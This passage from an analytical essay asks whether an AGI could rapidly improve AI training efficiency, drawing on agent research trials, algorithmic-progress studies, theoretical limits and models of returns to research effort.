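Nearly all these successes came from tasks with an automatic evaluator. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on tasks without one in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave the central questions of two unpublished AI papers to agents that used Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded what the agents wrote.

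The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They tested their ideas on data sets that were too small to give conclusive results. When other AI systems reviewed the drafts and pointed out serious faults, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

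Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues had also not yet tested newer models such as Fable 5. But inventing a training method for large models is more like this work than like making a kernel faster, because in both the researcher has to decide what to test and when to give up.

### A steady trickle so far

Most of these gains look small compared with the ordinary rate of progress. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, it rises by 1 per cent about every three days. The table converts four of the results into days or weeks of progress at that rate.

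| Result | Improvement | Equivalent at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's kernel for Gemini | 1% less training time | 3 days |
| Claude Code's speedrun record, May 2026 | 2% fewer steps | 1 week |
| Karpathy's autoresearch | 11% less training time | 5 to 6 weeks |
| Fable 5 in the speedrun, August 2026 | 17% fewer steps | 2 months |

Only the first is a gain in training a frontier model. The other three come from small models and may shrink at larger scale. Fable 5's result also didn't advance the state of the art, because people had already done better.

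The gains therefore look much more like a steady series of small improvements than a sudden discovery of many easy ones. AI systems have been improving AI software since at least 2024, and each result has added a little to what people were already doing. This is what we would expect in the years before AGI if the prior-depletion argument is right. The bugs and oversights that agents have found suggest that people leave some easy gains behind, but so far these have been worth a few per cent each, or about 11 per cent for 20 of them together.

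However, if the argument is right, successive systems should also find less and less in the same code, and nobody has tested this properly. Prime Intellect's models all started from the same point, so Fable 5's gains could include improvements that a weaker model would already have made. METR came closer by starting from a record that already included four contributions from agents, and its agents found little more. But it ran only six agents, all weaker than Fable 5.

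The published record may also overstate or understate AI's contribution. Companies like to announce their successes, which makes the contribution look larger than it is. But a company that found a way to train its best model with half the computing power would have a good reason to keep it secret.

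## How much improvement is left, and what it would do to the pace

AI systems have made only small improvements to their own code so far. That could mean that little improvement is left, in which case an AGI would find little however differently it thinks. It could also mean that a great deal is left and nobody has found it.

### Limits that mathematicians can prove

For some tasks, mathematicians can prove that no algorithm will ever do much better than the known ones. The standard example is sorting a list by comparing two items at a time. A list of *n* items can start in *n*! different orders, where *n*! means *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1. The program has to rearrange each of these differently, so its comparisons must tell them all apart. One comparison has two possible results, so *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2^*k* orders. That gives a minimum for *k*:

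```
2^k ≥ n!,   so   k ≥ log2(n!) ≈ n·log2(n) − 1.44·n
```

Sorting a million items therefore takes at least 18.49 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, an algorithm from 1945 that sorts each half of the list and then combines the halves, never takes more than 18.95 million. An AGI could save at most about 2.4 per cent of those comparisons, however differently it thought.

The proof covers only comparisons. AlphaDev's sorting routines were faster because they used fewer instructions of other kinds. A program can also sort without comparisons, for example by putting whole numbers into piles by their last digit, then by the digit before it, and so on.

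Mathematicians know less about the limits of matrix multiplication. Any method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices has to write down the *n*² entries of the answer, so the number of operations must grow at least as fast as *n*². Zadeh's record grows as about *n*^2.37116. For matrices with a million rows, that is about 170 times *n*², ignoring constant factors, and Strassen's method, which programmers can use in practice, is about 70,000 times *n*². Nobody has proved whether any method grows more slowly than the record.

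For learning, there isn't even a useful minimum, since a network that happened to start with the right parameters would need no training. A proof about sorting starts from an exact description of the task, but nobody has one for everything a capable AI system must be able to do. The training a system needs also depends on the patterns in its data and how well its design suits them. No design would beat any other when averaged over every possible dataset. Real text and images are a tiny, highly patterned fraction of those datasets, and nobody can describe their patterns precisely enough to calculate the least training needed to learn them.

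A system can't learn a fact that its data neither contain nor imply, and it can't predict the truly random part of a text. But we can't infer from these limits how efficiently it could learn everything else.

### Signs of slack

No limit has been proven, so we have to look for signs that present methods are wasteful. Past methods certainly were. Sotala cites a 43,000-fold algorithmic gain in production planning, which works out at about twofold a year for 15 years. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But sorting algorithms also improved a great deal before they reached their limit, so we can't infer much from past waste about how much improvement remains.

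The human brain is better evidence, because it shows that it is possible to learn from much less data. Someone who heard and read 30,000 words a day would take in about 220 million words by the age of 20. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes the largest models as training on hundreds of trillions of tokens. Even 100 trillion tokens is roughly 75 trillion English words, or about 340,000 times as many as that person took in.

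This gap may not have narrowed much. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) doubts that developers have made much progress on sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to become competent at something. He suggests that they have mostly given models wider and better data instead.

The comparison overstates people's advantage in some ways. A child also learns by seeing, touching and trying things, and starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. Language models learn far more facts and languages than any person.

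A method that needed less data wouldn't necessarily need less computing power. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts a human lifetime of learning at about 10²⁴ operations. A common estimate for training GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵, only 20 times as many. The brain seems able to learn from little text partly because it does a great deal of processing for each word.

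Needing less data would still help where data are scarce. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

### A simple core of intelligence

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the gap between brains and language models points to one very large undiscovered improvement. In 2025 he argued that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. His main evidence is the cortex, the outer part of the brain, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm built from about 100 million similar units. Its design has to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes, along with the design of the rest of the body, yet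 humans have used the same brain to invent farming, science and rockets.

Byrnes guesses that a system using the brain's method could learn to think at a human level on a single gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing power developers used to train language models in 2022. He also thinks getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research.

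Critics reply that a simple idea can take a long time to find and develop. One points out that the core of today's language models would fit in a 30-page guide, but researchers needed years to get it working this well. Another argues that evolution improves things one small step at a time, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were each useful on their own. If so, engineers copying it should get partial benefits along the way. Someone else answered that inventors also developed the steam engine gradually, from cruder machines, but if you copy a modern one piece by piece, it may do nothing until you fit the last piece.

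Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have happened years earlier are rare in technologies with huge profit potential. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. The suitcase example is weak because far fewer engineers worked on suitcases than work on AI, but the brain does show that some better method exists.

His argument supports the last part of the claim about easy gains, that the improvements are large, much more than it supports the first part. He expects people to discover the new method, with language models as helpful tools, and he thinks it would lead to superintelligence even without self-improvement. In his view, the largest gain comes from the discovery that makes AGI possible, before any AGI exists to look for it.

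### An estimate of the ceiling

Forethought's 2025 note tries to estimate how much AI software can still improve. It starts by assuming that GPT-6 would need 10²⁹ operations to train, a figure extrapolated from the growth between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and compares this with the 10²⁴ operations of a human lifetime.

| Source of improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| Learning as efficiently as a person | 10⁵ |
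| Better data and better algorithms than a person has | 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ |
| Total | 10⁹ to 10¹⁵, with a midpoint of 10¹² |

The second row reflects how little of their lives people spend in focused study, and the need for brains to be small, cool and able to grow from a single cell. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and has limited confidence in it.

The first row depends on a guess about a model that did not yet exist, and on the assumption that one of that model's operations is as useful as one of the brain's. If GPT-6 had needed only 10²⁷ operations for the same ability, the total would be 100 times smaller. The second row is even less certain, because nobody has built a learner better than the brain that could be measured. Part of that row's gain also comes from better data, which the claim about easy gains excludes.

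Even if 10¹² is a million times too high, there is probably much more room to improve learning algorithms than sorting algorithms. But the estimate doesn't show that any of the improvement is easy to find. Someone in 1900 could have calculated that fuel contained enough energy to reach the Moon without knowing how to build a rocket that could get there.

### How fast people are already improving AI

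An AGI would add its gains to progress that people and weaker systems were already making. Estimates of how much training efficiency improves each year vary widely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho lists studies whose central estimates run from threefold to 20-fold a year, with error ranges that span about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. He guesses tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

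The estimates vary so much partly because they rely on few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the training computation. At that rate, algorithms would improve fivefold every month, or about 244 million-fold a year (5¹²). Epoch AI uses this figure as an example of the absurd results the method can produce.

Some of the apparent efficiency gains also depend on what researchers count. In distillation, a small model learns from the answers of a large one, called its teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance and needed about 3 per cent as much computing power to train. Anyone who left out the computing power used to train the teacher would record a more than thirtyfold improvement.

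Much of the progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Patel and Han trained small models using the public methods and public data collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, in different combinations. With the largest budget they tried, 10¹⁹ operations, better data cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12, while better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. Most of the data improvements came from selecting better parts of the web.

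Patel and Han warn that this understates the value of better models, which also let developers train at sizes where older designs would break down. Careful data selection may also help large models less than small ones. Still, if most of the yearly gain came from data, the algorithms have been improving more slowly than the headline rates suggest.

Their results also show why we can't simply multiply gains. Multiplying the factors of 12 and 3.7 gives 44, but they measured a combined improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. If an AGI found 21 separate improvements, the total could likewise be much smaller than the product of their individual gains.

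### A few changes that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace past gains to particular inventions. They trained small models with and without individual changes, such as new optimisers and new ways to encode each word's position. Most of these changes improved efficiency less than twofold. Combined with the switch to the transformer, the changes improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

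That is far smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated for 2012 to 2023. To explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues looked for changes whose benefits grow as developers use more computing power.

Gundlach and colleagues found two improvements whose benefit grows with computing power. The larger was the move to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads a text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a modern transformer to reach an easy accuracy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, which takes a longer training run. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, they estimated a 352-fold gain from moving to an early transformer.

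The other change was a new rule for dividing computing power between a bigger network and more data. In 2020, researchers recommended putting most of any increase into the network. Two years later, others showed that the data should grow just as fast as the network. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction made training 3.7 times more efficient at 2023 computing budgets.

The two changes, multiplied by a factor of 2.6 from everything else, give a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two changes account for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally.

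However, the experiments used networks of at most 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold figure extrapolates their results to budgets about 100,000 times larger. A small error in the estimate of how fast the LSTM improves with size would change that figure a lot. Gundlach and colleagues also took their figures for some other improvements, including data, from earlier research.

If they are roughly right, Hanson was wrong to expect AI to advance mainly through many small contributions, at least for training efficiency, because one new design, the transformer, improved it far more than a decade of adjustments did. An AGI that found another change as good would make a very large improvement with a single idea.

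But small experiments can fail to show that an algorithmic idea is valuable. An AGI could think of an idea as important as the transformer on its first day and still reject it if it had neither the computing power for a large test nor a theory that predicted the result.

Changes of this kind also make a yearly rate of progress hard to interpret, because the rate depends on what the models are compared with. Suppose developers add a feature that makes every transformer twice as efficient, and then train larger and larger models with it. The models improve by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, even if nobody invents anything else, because the transformer's advantage grows with size. They stay exactly twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer of the same size.

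### What a gain is worth in time

A simple formula converts a gain into years of ordinary progress. If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* a year, it grows by *g*^*t* in *t* years. A one-off gain of *G* is therefore worth the time at which *g*^*t* equals *G*:

```
t = ln(G) / ln(g)
```

The table applies the formula to gains of different sizes. The slowest rate is the one Gundlach and colleagues calculated, and the fastest is the highest central estimate on Epoch AI's list.

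| One-off gain | At 2.1-fold a year | At 3-fold | At 10-fold | At 20-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% less computing power | 5 days | 3 days | 1.6 days | 1.2 days |
| 2 times as efficient | 11 months | 7.6 months | 3.6 months | 2.8 months |
| 10 times | 3.1 years | 2.1 years | 1 year | 9 months |
| 1,000 times | 9.3 years | 6.3 years | 3 years | 2.3 years |
| 10¹² times | 37 years | 25 years | 12 years | 9 years |

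The faster AI is already improving, the less time a given gain saves. If AI is improving tenfold a year, an AGI would have to make training ten times more efficient to put developers even a year ahead.

Ho and colleagues applied the same calculation to the transformer, which they estimated made training about seven times more efficient. Their estimate of the total efficiency gain at the time was about 20,000-fold in nine years, or threefold a year, so the transformer was worth nearly two years of progress. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a larger estimate for the transformer, 60-fold, to the same research, which would be worth 3.7 years. Their own estimate is 352-fold, which would be worth 5.3 years. Even this is well short of the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts looked for in the history of technology, though many people consider the transformer the most important invention in modern AI.

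The formula also assumes that nobody else was about to find the gain. Suppose an AGI finds a tenfold improvement that people would have found a year later. At a pace of threefold a year, developers would at first be 2.1 years ahead. The lead would disappear after a year, because they would have had the improvement by then without the AGI. A difference effect would give a longer lead, since it consists of improvements that people were not about to find.

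### Whether one gain leads to another

The calculation so far treats the gain as a single step. But if AI systems do the research, a more efficient AI can do more of it, and so find further improvements. Whether these add up to a lasting acceleration depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research ever done on it doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the total research makes the software four times as efficient, and if *r* is 0.5, only about 1.4 times.

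Suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed amount of hardware. When efficiency doubles, the hardware can run twice as many AI researchers. Eventually they will have done twice as much research as they would have without the improvement, which leads to another *r* doublings. Those doublings lead to *r*² more, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the original doubling leads in the end to a limited total:

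```
1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)   doublings
```

If *r* is 0.5, an initial doubling leads to two doublings in total, including the first. If *r* is 0.8, the total is five, although the later ones take a very long time. If *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

In the same model, each new doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much total research as the last, but twice as many researchers are working on it, so it takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months. Forty doublings are a factor of about 10¹², the midpoint of Forethought's estimate.

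| *r* | Time for the second doubling | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | about 510 years | longer than the age of the universe |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 12 years | 2,700 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years | 20 years |
| 1.07 | 5.7 months | 4.1 years | 9.4 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 19.8 months | 20.5 months |

If *r* is 0.8, the AGI gets nowhere near the ceiling in any period we care about, so it hardly matters whether the ceiling is a million or a trillion times above present methods. If *r* is 2, the AGI could get from the tenth doubling to the fortieth in less than three weeks, and the ceiling would determine how capable it became.

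In reality, *r* couldn't stay constant all the way to the limit. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a feedback loop can be strong enough to accelerate progress for a while and then weaken. So an AGI could have a burst of rapid self-improvement that ended long before it reached the limit.

The effect on the pace also depends on which improvements the AGI finds. Suppose *r* is 0.8 and it finds a tenfold gain at once. If the gain came from the list of ideas people were already working through, it used up ones that would normally have taken about 18 times as much research as everyone had done before. There are now ten times as many AI researchers, but the next doubling needs 18 times as much work, so the pace falls to about 56 per cent of what it was.

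If the gain instead came from improvements that people would never have found, the ordinary ideas would be no harder to find than before. With ten times as many researchers working on them, progress would at first be ten times as fast, then slow down again because *r* is below 1. A difference effect could therefore increase the pace much more than the same gain from extra speed or copies would, at least temporarily.

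### What *r* might be

Economists estimate *r* as ln *g* / ln *h*, where *g* is the factor by which software efficiency grows each year and *h* is the factor by which research effort grows. Research effort has grown about threefold a year. If efficiency also grew threefold, *r* would be 1. If it grew tenfold, as Ho guesses, *r* would be 2.1, and if it grew 2.1-fold, *r* would be 0.68. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency has grown is therefore enough by itself to leave unclear whether *r* is above or below 1.

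*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a central estimate of 1.07, with a 95 per cent range from 0.45 to 2.52. That estimate applies to efficiency, meaning how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power. The paper's model also requires AI to become able to do a growing share of research tasks. Simpler models leave out this second condition and treat research as a single quantity. As the paper notes, they imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

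The central estimate for the second condition is 3.45, which is above 1, but the range runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The lower of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates, and efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations. AI progress became self-sustaining in 49 per cent of all the simulations. That share was zero in the fifth of the simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest.

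An AGI, as defined here, can do nearly all the research tasks, so it would largely meet the second condition. Whether its first gains led to many more would then depend mainly on the returns to efficiency, which are close to the dividing line.

The usual estimates of *r* may be too high. Over the period they cover, developers were using much more computing power every year as well as doing more research. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the gains attributed to research may have depended on larger training runs. If most past progress came from using the transformer at ever larger sizes, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, it would have slowed on fixed hardware, however many researchers there were. Ho makes a similar argument for Epoch AI and now considers a software-driven explosion less likely than before, but still gives about a 15 per cent chance of AI software becoming 100,000 times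 more efficient in a single year.

Existing estimates also measure the computing power needed to train AI, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power needed to run them. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how similar the returns are for training and running. A tenfold improvement in training might produce a more capable researcher, or more versions to choose from, without producing ten times as many researchers. Whitfill and Wu show that if thinking can't easily replace computing power in experiments, progress may not accelerate even when *r* is above 1.

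Other feedback loops could make up for a low *r*. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include the effects of automating research in other industries and of higher economic output paying for more research. In their simulation, automating all software research and just 5 per cent of research elsewhere leads to explosive growth within six years. These loops depend on automation and investment, so they would work just as well if the AGI thought as people do.
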